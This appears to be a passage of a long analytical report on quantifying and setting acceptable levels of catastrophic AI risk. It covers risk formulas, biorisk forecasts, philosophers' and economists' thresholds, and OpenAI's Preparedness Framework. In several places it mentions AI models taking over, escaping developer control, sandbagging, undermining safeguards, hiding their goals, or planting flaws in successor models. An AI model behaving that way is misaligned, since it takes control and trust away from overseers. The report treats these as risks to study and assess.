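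Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends partly on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Economists measure this with *r*, the returns to research effort. Once AI does all the research, progress slows over time if *r* is below 1, continues at the same rate if it equals 1, and accelerates if it is above 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed that high and nothing else slowed the research, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half.

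There may well be other obstacles. Experiments need computing power, some tasks may be hard to automate, and a training run can take three months or more. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord (2026) emphasises how long each cycle of improvement takes. However large each improvement is, capability cannot grow towards infinity by a fixed date unless that time shrinks towards zero, though progress could still be extremely fast. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that AI researchers are divided over whether an intelligence explosion is possible.

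The barrier to catastrophe on this route is having time to notice a problem and respond. Ord worries that larger jumps between releases would remove society's chance to learn from the ill effects of moderately powerful systems. A company or government could preserve that chance by slowing down, but it would have to decide to do so early.

In the scenario suggested in 2024, GPT-5 makes training a hundred times cheaper through a single discovery that becomes public, which doesn't require an intelligence explosion. The reader who proposed it assumed that training budgets roughly follow a *power law*, so each time the price falls by some multiple, the number of institutions able to pay it rises by a fixed multiple. Suppose five companies can afford to train such a model. If the number of institutions is inversely proportional to the price, a hundredfold cut raises it to 500. If it is inversely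 proportional to the square of the price, the cut raises it to 50,000. Five companies might keep a voluntary agreement to stop, but 500 institutions in many countries almost certainly wouldn't.

Even if OpenAI withdrew GPT-5, nobody could withdraw a training method that had already been published. But training gets cheaper even without such a breakthrough, so the per-model risk would come from how much sooner the saving arrived and from what people could have agreed in the meantime.

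### Multiplying the factors

For each route, the probability is

P(able) × P(attempted, given able) × P(safeguards fail) × P(beyond recovery)

and the total is the sum over all the routes. The third and fourth factors also assume that everything before them has happened. Wisakanto and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, suggest a similar formula with three factors: the capability exists, someone misuses it, and harm follows.

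The meaning of "beyond recovery" depends on the outcome. For an existential catastrophe, it means that humanity never recovers. For a catastrophe that kills thousands, it means only that nobody contains the damage before it reaches that scale, even if the world recovers later.

The routes to catastrophe must not overlap, or the same disaster will be counted twice. If a model escapes its developer's control and then attacks a power grid, the disaster should be counted under loss of control or under cyberattack, but not both. A little double counting hardly matters when the risks are small. If two independent routes each have a 1% probability, the chance of at least one occurring is 1.99%, and adding the two probabilities gives 2%.

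The following figures are illustrations and not anyone's own estimates. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model will be able to take over, a 20% chance that it would try, and a 50% chance that the safeguards would then fail. Nobody could reverse a takeover, so the last factor is 1:

10% × 20% × 50% × 1 = 1%

Someone more optimistic might put the chances at 1%, 10% and 10%:

1% × 10% × 10% × 1 = 0.01%, or one in 10,000

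The results match the commenter's and Miller's figures for GPT-5, although neither of them explained their number this way. The optimist here has a lower number for all three uncertain factors, but the result would still be one in 10,000 if the safeguards factor stayed at 50% and only the first two were ten times smaller, at 1% and 2%. A tenfold disagreement on each of two factors makes a hundredfold difference in the result. Neither person has to hold an extreme view on any single factor, and they may agree completely about how well safeguards work.

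Häggström says there are no reliable probabilities for the release of a new AI model, and multiplying guesses doesn't produce any. The formula is more useful for finding which factor two people should be arguing about.

### What experts estimated for epidemics

Biological misuse is the route to catastrophe for which experts have given the most explicit numbers. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 *superforecasters*, people with a strong record of predicting world events. It asked them how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Participants then revised their answers for 13 scenarios about what AI models could do, and for scenarios with added safeguards.

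| Scenario | Median expert's annual risk |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on models and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The safeguards together remove about nine tenths of the increase in the influenza scenario. Companies would have to keep leading models' weights private and protect the models against *jailbreaking*, or tricking a model into ignoring its rules, and governments would have to require DNA suppliers by law to screen customers and orders.

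Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The experts were probably assuming that a model with that score would also be a great help in a real laboratory. A later trial cast doubt on this, so o3's result is not enough to conclude that the risk is now 1.5%.

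In the trial, 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks related to making a virus. Only 5.2% of those with access to mid-2025 models completed the three main tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet, a difference that could easily be chance. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters to predict the results, and the median forecast for the group with AI was 27%. After seeing the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate for a major outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said that a future trial in which AI made novices five times as successful would raise it to 0.7%. Individual estimates varied widely. In the first round, a quarter of the forecasters gave 0.005% or less and another quarter gave 1% or more, a 200-fold difference on a single route to catastrophe.

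Righetti's model of lone attackers roughly agrees with the survey. It multiplies the number of people with the necessary skill by the chances that they avoid capture, try to make a virus and start an epidemic. The annual risk rises from 0.15% to about 1% if AI provides substantial help with both laboratory work and planning, though the range around the higher figure is wide, from 0.15% to 13%. Righetti counts only epidemics that kill at least 10,000 people and leaves out larger groups of attackers, so the figures are not directly comparable with the survey's. Righetti is also an author of both studies, which makes their rough agreement weaker evidence.

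These are annual risks from all available AI models together, and part of the total would exist without AI. Subtracting the 0.3% baseline from 1.5% leaves 1.2 percentage points for the whole model class. The risk from any one model would usually be lower.

### Where the formula breaks down

The multiplication is correct only if each factor is estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. People easily forget this and estimate each factor separately. For example, a model might have a 10% chance of being highly capable, and the developer's monitoring might fail 50% of the time against a highly capable model but 1% of the time against any other, an average of 5.9%. Someone who multiplies 10% by that average gets 0.59%. But only a highly capable model can cause the disaster, so the right failure rate to use is 50%. If the model is certain to try, the risk is therefore 5%, more than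 eight times the first estimate.

Ability can also affect how many people try. Righetti assumes that people without a doctorate in laboratory biology would be twice as likely to attempt an attack if AI could coach them. Links between factors can also lower the risk. For example, a company may add safeguards after a test reveals a dangerous ability. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which applies the SaferAI method to cyberattacks, models such links with a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of the factors that specifies how the probability of each depends on others.

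A sum over routes also leaves out every route that nobody has thought of, so even a careful total is too low by an unknown amount. One remedy is to add a term for "something else", but there is no method for deciding how big it should be. The fourth mistake on the list of the forum writer who put GPT-6 at 0.4% or more is a term of this kind. Slow changes are also hard to include because they have no clear moment at which a safeguard fails. Murray and colleagues say their method may not work for diffuse risks that build up through a series of effects over time.

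Harm through a successor fits the formula worst. If GPT-5 had helped OpenAI build a dangerous model two years early, GPT-5 itself might have passed every test and never harmed anyone. The relevant quantity is the chance that it brings the successor forward, multiplied by the extra danger from the early arrival. With invented figures, a 30% chance of bringing it forward and a rise in the successor's risk from 10% to 12% give

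30% × (12% − 10%) = 0.6%

GPT-5's share of the 12% should be less than the whole, because the successor was coming anyway, but more than zero, because of the lost time. A model that deliberately plants a flaw in its successor is even harder to account for. Ord warns that a single unaligned AI could corrupt all the systems that follow it. The chance of catastrophe from every later model would then depend on whether anyone had detected the first one.

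## How much catastrophic risk people consider acceptable

People have proposed limits on catastrophic risk from AI that range from zero to one in three, but these limits cover different things. Some are for the risk in one year, some for one model and some for AI as a whole. The difference matters because a risk of one in 10,000 every year comes to about 1% over a century.

Standards in some older fields, including American defence, set thresholds for acceptable risk. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI safety researchers have developed ways to assess risk without first deciding how much of it the public should bear. According to the paper, promoters of AI filled this gap with arms-race reasoning, which favours fast adoption even if this lowers safety standards.

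### No risk, or almost none

The strictest view is that nobody should ever risk human extinction. The short essay *On extinction risk over time and AI* argues that people who accept such a risk once can be talked into it again and again, until extinction is almost certain. Promising to stop later doesn't help, because the same reasoning will justify another postponement. The essay allows exceptions if AI would lower the overall risk of extinction, for instance by helping to prevent nuclear war, or if the alternative would be even worse than extinction, such as a permanent world dictatorship.

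Repeated gambles make extinction almost certain only if the risks don't shrink fast enough. If someone accepts a 1% risk, then 0.5%, then 0.25% and so on, the total risk stays below 2%. One commenter on the essay also pointed out that a company building advanced AI may hope to reach a safe and stable world where nobody has to gamble again.

A limit of zero would also rule out ordinary life. Häggström notes that even crossing a street has a tiny chance of setting off a global catastrophe, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped start a world war. He would not object to GPT-5 if its chance of ending civilisation were 10^-30.

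The lowest limit above zero comes from an older dispute, over whether a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States could destroy the Earth. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* starts from British rules on radioactive waste, which in effect forbid a risk above one in a million per year of killing about five people. Keeping the expected number of deaths the same for a disaster that kills eight billion gives

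(1/1,000,000) × 5 / 8,000,000,000 ≈ 6 × 10^-16

per year. The paper puts the limit far below 10^-15, or one in a quadrillion, because it considers a single disaster that kills everyone worse than many small ones with the same expected death toll.

Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI and a signatory of the 2023 pause letter, has a very strict limit, though it is millions of times looser than this. In December 2025 he told the journalist Damian Whitworth, in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, that if the acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is one in ten million per year, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes his pre-trial testimony for Elon Musk's case against Sam Altman, in which he gave a similar figure,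 one in 100 million per year, and compared the risk from AI with the background risk from asteroids and similar dangers.

Russell's figure for meltdowns, one in ten million per year, is a thousand times stricter than the American rule. According to *Affirmative safety* (2024), designers of nuclear reactors must show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years. Russell may have meant an accident that releases a lot of radiation, though, and core damage doesn't always do that. If extinction is 10 to 100 times less acceptable than a meltdown, as he assumes, the American figure implies a limit between one in 100,000 and one in a million per year.

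On the other hand, making the limit for extinction 10 to 100 times stricter than the limit for a meltdown is a small adjustment compared with the difference in deaths. If a meltdown killed 10,000 people, extinction would kill 800,000 times as many. A limit that fell in proportion to deaths would be about one in eight trillion per year. Russell's range is better read as a judgement about what the public would tolerate than as the result of a calculation.

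He concluded that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow. With a limit of one in 100 million per year, this implies a current risk of 0.1 to 1% per year. Some heads of AI companies have put the overall risk at 10 to 25%, which gives roughly the same range when spread over 25 to 100 years. A limit a thousand times looser would still be well below that range, so the exact limit hardly matters to someone who believes those estimates. It matters more to someone who thinks GPT-5 carries a risk of one in a million, because that risk is above the original limit but below the looser one.

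NDTV's *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World* reports that Russell has also asked governments to set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence. A financial crash caused by AI would then have a different limit from extinction.

### From one in 10,000 to one in three

Miller was willing to accept at most a one in 10,000 risk of catastrophe from each new GPT. He estimated the risk from GPT-5 at that same level, so he would have been content for OpenAI to release it and then pause. He was very optimistic about what AI could do if people could make it safe, and he thought curing ageing should be a top priority and was worth some risk.

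Miller said he would accept a higher risk if someone had a concrete plan for using AI to prevent pandemics and other man-made disasters. Without one, he expected AI to increase those dangers before it reduced them. He thought AI might eventually help with climate change and nuclear war, but that this could take several more generations of GPT, and each would carry its own risk.

Aaronson puts his Faust parameter at 2% for AI development as a whole. According to Häggström, Aaronson reasons that many other things threaten to wipe out humanity even if nobody builds advanced AI, and that the hope of AI saving us from them is worth a 2% chance that it kills us.

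This argument depends heavily on how large the other threats are. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites Toby Ord's estimate of about a one in six chance of extinction by 2100, with about 10 percentage points from AI. That leaves a little under 7 points for everything else. To offset a 2% risk of its own, AI would have to remove about 30% of that non-AI risk.

One participant in the discussion of Miller's post considered Ord's figures many orders of magnitude too high, and put the extinction risk from nuclear war at about six in a trillion per year. If that is right, protection from other causes of extinction can't justify a risk anywhere close to 2%, and the case for taking the risk has to rest on cures and prosperity. The same participant put the risk from asteroids at about two in 100 trillion per year. Using that figure in Russell's comparison with natural dangers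 could produce a much stricter limit than his own.

Matthew Barnett, another participant, gave the highest limit. He said he would be OK with pausing if the chance of doom from AI was more than one in three, though he called this answer off-the-cuff and added caveats. Despite accepting that much overall risk, he had attended a protest against Meta because he thought its approach to safety wasn't very thoughtful.

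| Person or work | Highest acceptable risk | What the limit applies to |
|---|---|---|
| *On extinction risk over time and AI* | Zero, with two exceptions | Any choice that risks extinction |
| *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* | Far below 10^-15 | Each year |
| Russell | One in a billion to one in 100 million | Each year |
| Miller | One in 10,000 | Each new GPT |
| Aaronson | 2% | AI as a whole |
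| Barnett | One in three | AI as a whole |

The total risk would reach Aaronson's 2% after about 200 new GPTs at Miller's limit, or after about two million years at Russell's limit of one in 100 million per year. Miller and Aaronson are therefore closer than they first appear, at least if there are only a few dozen more large steps in AI, but Russell is far from both.

### The dispute over 800,000 expected deaths

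One reader was shocked by Miller's limit. With eight billion people alive, a one in 10,000 chance of killing everyone costs, on average,

1/10,000 × 8,000,000,000 = 800,000 lives

even without counting future generations. The reader called this wild, and said Miller must have high expectations of GPT-5.

Someone else replied that any choice affecting the whole of civilisation will involve huge numbers of lives. Miller was comparing AI with other existential risks, which threaten just as many lives. If GPT-5 reduced those other risks by two in 10,000, that would count as saving 1.6 million people by the same arithmetic. Including future generations would make both numbers far larger without changing which was bigger.

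The reply shows that 800,000 expected deaths can't settle the question alone, but Miller still needs a benefit of similar size to offset them. His major consideration was protection from other disasters, and he thought AI would probably make those disasters more likely at first. The reader's objection is therefore stronger against GPT-5 than against advanced AI in general.

A third participant, the one with the very low estimates for nuclear war and asteroids, thought 800,000 was much too low because it left out disasters that kill many people but not everyone. They assumed that deaths would follow a *Pareto distribution*, a formula in which large events are rarer than small ones but not vanishingly rare:

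P(more than x deaths) = (m / x)^1.6

Here *m* is the smallest possible number of deaths. The exponent, 1.6, is a value that fits deaths in wars. If the chance of eight billion deaths is one in 10,000, then

m = 8 billion × (1/10,000)^(1/1.6) ≈ 25.3 million

and the average is *m* × 1.6 / 0.6, or about 67.5 million. (The participant's own figure was 67.6 million.) That is more than the 61 million people who died of all causes in 2023.

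This calculation is wrong because it treats the release of GPT-5 as certain to kill at least 25.3 million people, the smallest toll it allows. Nobody in the discussion believed that, and it did not happen. A Pareto distribution can describe how bad a disaster is if one happens, but its average must then be multiplied by the chance of a disaster. If that chance is 1% and the chance of extinction is still one in 10,000, the average toll falls to 12 million, but the formula then implies that every disaster kills at least 450 million people.

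The odd results come from combining the pattern of wars with Miller's probability of extinction. If AI disasters start at 10,000 deaths and get rarer with size as wars do, only about one in 2.8 billion of them would kill everyone. Someone who believes AI disasters resemble wars should therefore put the chance of extinction from GPT-5 far below one in 10,000, rather than keep Miller's figure and raise the expected toll to 67 million.

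The resemblance may also not hold. Armies surrender or run out of weapons, whereas an AI system trying to take over might either fail early or succeed completely, so death tolls would cluster at the two extremes. The participant conceded that very large disasters probably become rare faster than the formula assumes. They thought this strengthened the argument, since smaller disasters would then account for more of the expected deaths.

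They were right that 800,000 expected deaths is a minimum. How much to add depends on the chance of lesser disasters. A 1% chance of one that kills a million people would add 10,000 expected deaths, while a 1% chance of one that kills 80 million would double the total.

### Häggström on the release of GPT-5

In August 2025, just before GPT-5's release, Häggström compared Altman's decision to release it with a taxi driver's offer to jump a bridge that is starting to open. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing you and your family, so you would refuse. With GPT-5, nobody knew the probability of disaster, eight billion lives were at stake instead of four, and Altman had not asked the people at risk, as the driver did. GPT-5 could also do far more good than saving five minutes. Häggström nevertheless concluded that Altman had an even stronger duty to hold back than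 the driver.

He then asked whether a one in a million chance that GPT-5 kills everyone would be acceptable. That is 8,000 expected deaths, which he called "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". But he was not willing to say the release was forbidden on this basis alone.

His hesitation comes from a long dispute over multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous consequences. The philosopher Blaise Pascal argued that even a small chance of eternal reward is worth any earthly sacrifice. By that reasoning, a large enough outcome can outweigh almost any improbability, and people who follow it end up basing their decisions on far-fetched possibilities. Häggström illustrates this with Nick Bostrom's estimates of how many people might live in the future. A conservative estimate of 10^16 raises the 8,000 expected deaths to 10 billion. Some larger estimates, which assume that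 humanity settles other galaxies, give trillions of expected deaths even at a probability of 10^-30, which taken literally would rule out everyday acts such as crossing a street.

Expected deaths are a worse guide to acceptable risk at a probability of 10^-30 than at one in a million. British radiation rules limit risks of one in a million per year when only a few people are in danger, and few would call those rules absurd. Expected deaths are therefore still a fairly good guide at one in a million, and a better one at Miller's one in 10,000.

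Häggström says only that his own Faust parameter is far above 10^-30 and far below the current risk, which he puts well into double-digit percentages. He accepts that people can contest this judgement but thinks developers should have to show convincingly that a model's risk is small before they release it. He warns against applying a figure like 2% to each release separately, since the risks would add up across GPT-6, GPT-7 and every rival model.

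Putting the burden of proof on developers makes sense when one company creates a risk for everyone else, because the company gets much of the benefit and knows the most about the product. But the standard of proof matters as much as who has to meet it. Requiring a company to show that a new kind of system has a risk below one in 100 million would amount to a ban, because no one understands such systems well enough to show that. Developers could more plausibly show that a model lacks the abilities needed for a particular disaster, though Häggström has little confidence in their tests.

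The physicists who built the first atomic bomb faced a similar problem. Some worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and three investigated. They reported that this was very unlikely, but that further work was "highly desirable". The test went ahead in July 1945. We now know that the atmosphere could not have caught fire, but the people who decided to go ahead were not certain of that.

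### Who has to agree

The taxi driver's question also raises the issue of consent. In medicine, a doctor explains the risks and each patient may refuse. Häggström sees no easy way to extend this to a technology that affects everybody. If each person had a veto, no large engineering project could go ahead. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has argued that anything less than a veto should not be called informed consent, because people could not opt out.

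Häggström would settle for democratic consent. He wants elections in which the risk from AI is a central issue and voters understand it, and said in 2025 that there had been none. In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), he asked that a solid majority of the world's population agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

Many of those people had probably never heard that they were exposed to this risk. A resignation post by Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives", drew more than 110 million views in September 2026. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), millions of people learned that week that AI researchers routinely calculate the odds of human extinction.

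People would still disagree after a worldwide vote, because how much risk is worth taking depends partly on a person's circumstances. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) points out that poor people have more to gain from economic growth, so it can be rational for them to accept a gamble that richer people should refuse. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, adds that old and sick people have less time to wait for a cure. A majority vote to go ahead would impose the risk of extinction on people who had voted against it, while some sick people could die if the majority voted to wait.

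### What people would give up by waiting

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, has tried to calculate how much risk the benefits of AI could justify. As a comment on *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs. growth* puts it, he is in effect modelling Aaronson's Faust parameter. In Jones's simplest model, a society decides how long to use an AI that raises economic growth to 10% per year, five times the American average over the past 150 years. In each year of use, the AI also has some chance of killing everyone. One more year is worth it as long as

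g ≥ δ × v

where *g* is the growth rate, δ is the annual risk of extinction and *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of average consumption. Jones takes a year of life in the United States to be worth about $250,000 and average consumption to be about $40,000, so *v* is about 6. If the risk is 1% per year, the expected loss is 6%, less than the 10% gain, and the society should use the AI. If the risk is 2%, the loss is 12% and it shouldn't start.

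As people get richer, an extra year of life becomes more valuable to them relative to extra consumption. They should stop using the AI when this relative value, *v*, reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on their risk aversion, which in this model also determines how quickly extra consumption stops improving their lives.

At the lowest level of risk aversion that Jones considers, known as logarithmic utility, each doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing. People then stop only after 40 years, when they are 55 times richer. With a 1% risk of extinction per year, their chance of surviving that long is e^(−0.4), or about 67%, so they accept a one in three chance of extinction. With risk aversion of 2, they stop after 4.5 years, when they are 57% richer and have accepted a total risk of 4%. With risk aversion of 3, they accept 2%.

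Jones chose the annual risks of 1% and 2% as illustrations, so the one-in-three figure just follows from his assumptions. He shows how much the answer depends on them. If people are more risk averse, even infinite wealth has limited value to them, so no amount of growth can justify a large risk. Miller, who had only skimmed Jones's paper, guessed that the most important assumption would be how much less we value the future than the present. That has no effect in this simple version of the model, because both the growth and the extinction last forever.

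Medical progress raises the extinction risk that people in the model accept. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, describes a version of the model with a single chance of extinction instead of an annual one. People with risk aversion of 2 or 3 accept a chance of 2% or less for the sake of growth alone. If AI also cuts death rates in half, even those with risk aversion of 3 accept about 25%, because they care about their total chance of dying, whether from cancer or from AI.

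Growiec and Prettner, two economists who build on Jones's work, give a reason not to treat these deaths as equivalent. When one person dies, others live on and have children, but nobody is left after an extinction. Humanity may therefore have reason to be more cautious than each of its members. At the levels of risk aversion they consider realistic, a planner acting for everybody would pay a great deal to reduce the risk, and might choose not to develop the most powerful AI at all if some risk remained. They also worry that the political leaders and company heads who will decide seem unusually willing to take risks. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* is more favourable to accepting risk, and finds that a few per cent could be rational for humanity, although people who care only about their own survival should accept even more.

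All these economic models deal with AI that transforms the economy, which GPT-5 alone was never likely to do. But Jones's rule can give a rough limit for a single AI model. One that permanently raised everyone's consumption by 0.1% would justify a risk of 0.1% / 6, or about one in 6,000. Miller's one in 10,000 would be right for an AI model that raised consumption by 0.06%. These limits are probably too high, because a rival's product might have brought the same gain a few months later.

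Bostrom, a philosopher known for his early work on existential risk, makes the strongest case against long delays. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure the diseases that kill most of them, including ageing itself. Bostrom assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that they would have 1,400 if everyone's risk of dying stayed as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy when

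(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

or when *x* is below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the same calculation would give 33%.

Bostrom has since explained that he didn't mean a 97% risk was acceptable. His calculation leaves out, for instance, that most people would refuse to bet their remaining years on a small chance of a very long life. His more detailed models include this, along with safety research that makes AI less dangerous over time. In these models, launching as soon as possible is usually best when the initial risk is low, and a delay of a few years is typically best when it is higher. In many versions, the best plan includes a short pause after the AI exists but before its full release, because researchers can learn most from the real system.

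Häggström objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations and says nothing about consent. He thinks most people would find it outrageous to be asked what risk of being killed in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, and that they would not agree to even 1%. Bostrom deliberately counted only the interests of people alive today. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that he would not defend this as the correct moral view, all things considered, but that it might be part of one.

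Miller's 800,000 expected deaths are fewer than the number of people who die in five days at Bostrom's death rate. If releasing GPT-5 brought a cure for most causes of death five days closer, the lives saved would roughly offset a one in 10,000 risk, counting only people alive today. But faster progress could also bring more dangerous models sooner and leave less time to make them safe. The benefit of having the cure five days earlier would have to outweigh the loss of safety research.

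### Whether a pause would lower the risk

In June 2024, Lukas Gloor argued in *AI pause can be the best course of action* that people spend too much time debating how large the risk is. Gloor put it at 70%, but thought a pause could make sense at far lower levels. If there were a robust argument that waiting five years would cut the risk from 5% to 4%, Gloor thought waiting would clearly be good, even though some people would die of things that AI might have cured. By this reasoning, whether to pause depends on how much a pause would reduce the risk, so a 40% risk would be no reason to pause if pausing couldn't change it, even though it exceeds Barnett's limit of one in three.

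Whether the trade is clearly good depends on whose lives count. With eight billion people alive, lowering the risk by one percentage point saves 80 million lives in expectation. At 170,000 deaths per day, about 310 million people would die during the five-year pause. If AI could have prevented more than about a quarter of those deaths, the pause would lead to more deaths than it prevented among people alive today. AI is unlikely to prevent that many in its first five years, since new treatments need testing and take time to reach everyone. For someone who also cares about future generations, as Häggström does, the one percentage point matters much more, and Gloor's conclusion is far easier to defend.

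Gloor accepted that a pause might have bad side effects. Restarting research after a safety breakthrough could be politically hard, or a hostile country could catch up. He wanted people to judge the best pause that campaigners could realistically get, rather than one with no safeguards against these problems.

The size of the risk still matters, because a pause can't remove more risk than there is. If Miller was right about GPT-5, stopping that model would by itself have removed a risk of only one in 10,000. A five-year pause before GPT-5 would also need to make later models safer to reduce the risk by close to the one percentage point in Gloor's example.

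## The risk thresholds that companies and regulators apply

Miller, Aaronson and Russell each gave their limit as a probability. Companies deciding whether to release a model mostly use capability thresholds instead, such as the ability to help a beginner make a biological weapon. These thresholds don't measure how likely a catastrophe is once safeguards are working, or set a maximum acceptable likelihood.

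### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 15 April 2025) sets the rules for GPT-5 and its successors. It covers "severe harm", which means a catastrophe on the scale defined earlier, except that OpenAI counts grave injuries as well as deaths. It includes human extinction in this category and sets no stricter rule for it.

OpenAI currently tracks three areas of ability. To be tracked, an ability must be measurable and have a plausible way to cause severe harm. The harm must be one that people could not have caused with the tools of 2021, and it must either happen at once or be impossible to remedy.

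| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help when connected to laboratory equipment |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal |
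| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, shown by a superhuman research agent or by progress at five times the 2024 speed for several months |

In general, High means that a model makes an existing danger significantly worse, and Critical means that it creates a new kind of danger.

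OpenAI's three tracked areas do not include loss of control. It lists acting alone for long periods, self-replication, sandbagging and undermining safeguards as subjects for further research, because it does not yet understand these threats well enough to set levels for them. They come into play mainly once a model has reached High in a tracked area, when OpenAI must also assess what would happen if the model were *misaligned*, or pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. Because OpenAI requires a tracked danger to be measurable, its rules are least developed for what scared Tallinn most, a model that hides its real goals.

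Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, using the best available software tools, to find out what a determined attacker could get from it. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's own leaders, then judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. Before deciding, the group can ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as a laboratory study or tests by outsiders. OpenAI treats any one set of results as a lower bound on what the model can do, since people may later find better ways to use it.

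A model rated High in biology or cybersecurity needs safeguards against misuse before OpenAI releases it. One rated High in cybersecurity also needs safeguards against misalignment before OpenAI's own staff use it on a large scale. A High rating in self-improvement requires only security controls, such as protection against theft of the weights. The other two areas also require these controls, which OpenAI must have in place while it is developing the model.

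A Critical rating requires safeguards during development as well as deployment, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model. In April 2025, OpenAI had not yet worked out what the development safeguards should be, so its rule was to halt further development until it had. OpenAI applied this rule in August 2026.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August 2026 the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 August, describes those controls, which include isolating the model from the internet and monitoring its reasoning. OpenAI also promises a revised framework in that post. Two weeks later, it confirmed the Critical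 rating and approved Astra for release, using the 2025 definitions. Whether a partial pause satisfied the rule to halt depends on when OpenAI had "specified" adequate safeguards, which the framework leaves OpenAI to decide.

### What "sufficiently minimize" leaves open

For a model rated High or above, OpenAI's staff write a second report, on safeguards. It lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, how well they work and how much risk remains. To show that its safeguards against malicious users are sufficient, for example, OpenAI can argue that these users can't get past the model's refusals, that monitoring will catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access.

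The Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It can recommend release, ask for more tests or call for stronger safeguards. The chief executive or their appointee makes the final decision and may do so without the group. OpenAI's leadership chooses the group's members. Under the framework, only OpenAI's board can reverse a decision.

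OpenAI does not define "sufficiently", so one person could approve a release at a remaining risk of 1% while another refused it at one in a million, and both would be following the framework. A review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, argues that the phrase "doesn't really say anything", since sufficiently minimising the risk would be the right standard for any dangerous ability. OpenAI sets a target for how well each safeguard should work, but it chooses these targets case by case, and together they don't set a limit on the total risk.

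OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if another company releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must announce the change, judge that overall risk will not rise meaningfully, and stay more protective than the other company. This is reasonable if the aim is to limit the risk each model adds, because strict safeguards on one model achieve little when attackers can use another. But if every company reasoned this way, total risk might grow slightly with each release until it reached a level nobody would have accepted at the start.

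### The 2023 rule against releasing anything above "medium"

The limit in the first version, which OpenAI (2023) adopted in December, looks firmer. OpenAI scored each model on four levels, from low to critical, both without and with safeguards. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or below with safeguards, and could develop it further only if it scored high or below.

In biology, a medium rating meant that a model meaningfully helped existing experts make a known threat. High included models that gave such help to anyone with basic training, such as an introductory university course. The 2023 rule therefore contained a judgement about acceptable danger, because it let OpenAI release a model that helped experts but not one that still helped beginners after the company had added safeguards. In cybersecurity, a medium model might save skilled attackers more than half their time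 on important tasks.

The weakness was that OpenAI scored the safeguarded model by rerunning the same capability tests, and a model that refuses to answer gets a low score even if a simple trick would get it to answer. OpenAI called this approach flawed when it replaced it in 2025. The newer method examines each safeguard separately and gives better evidence about what attackers can do, but OpenAI also dropped the fixed limit. It could have kept a limit, for instance by requiring evidence that beginners who try to get around the safeguards still get no more than a medium level of help.

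Some of the other changes loosened the rules and some tightened them. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion and dropped its plan for yearly safety drills. But it also made the cybersecurity rules stricter, so a model can reach Critical sooner. In 2023, a model was Critical only if it could exploit flaws "across all software projects", or invent and carry out new kinds of attack. Under the 2025 wording, being able to exploit flaws in many well-protected critical systems is enough.

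### Anthropic's policy and its threshold for AI research

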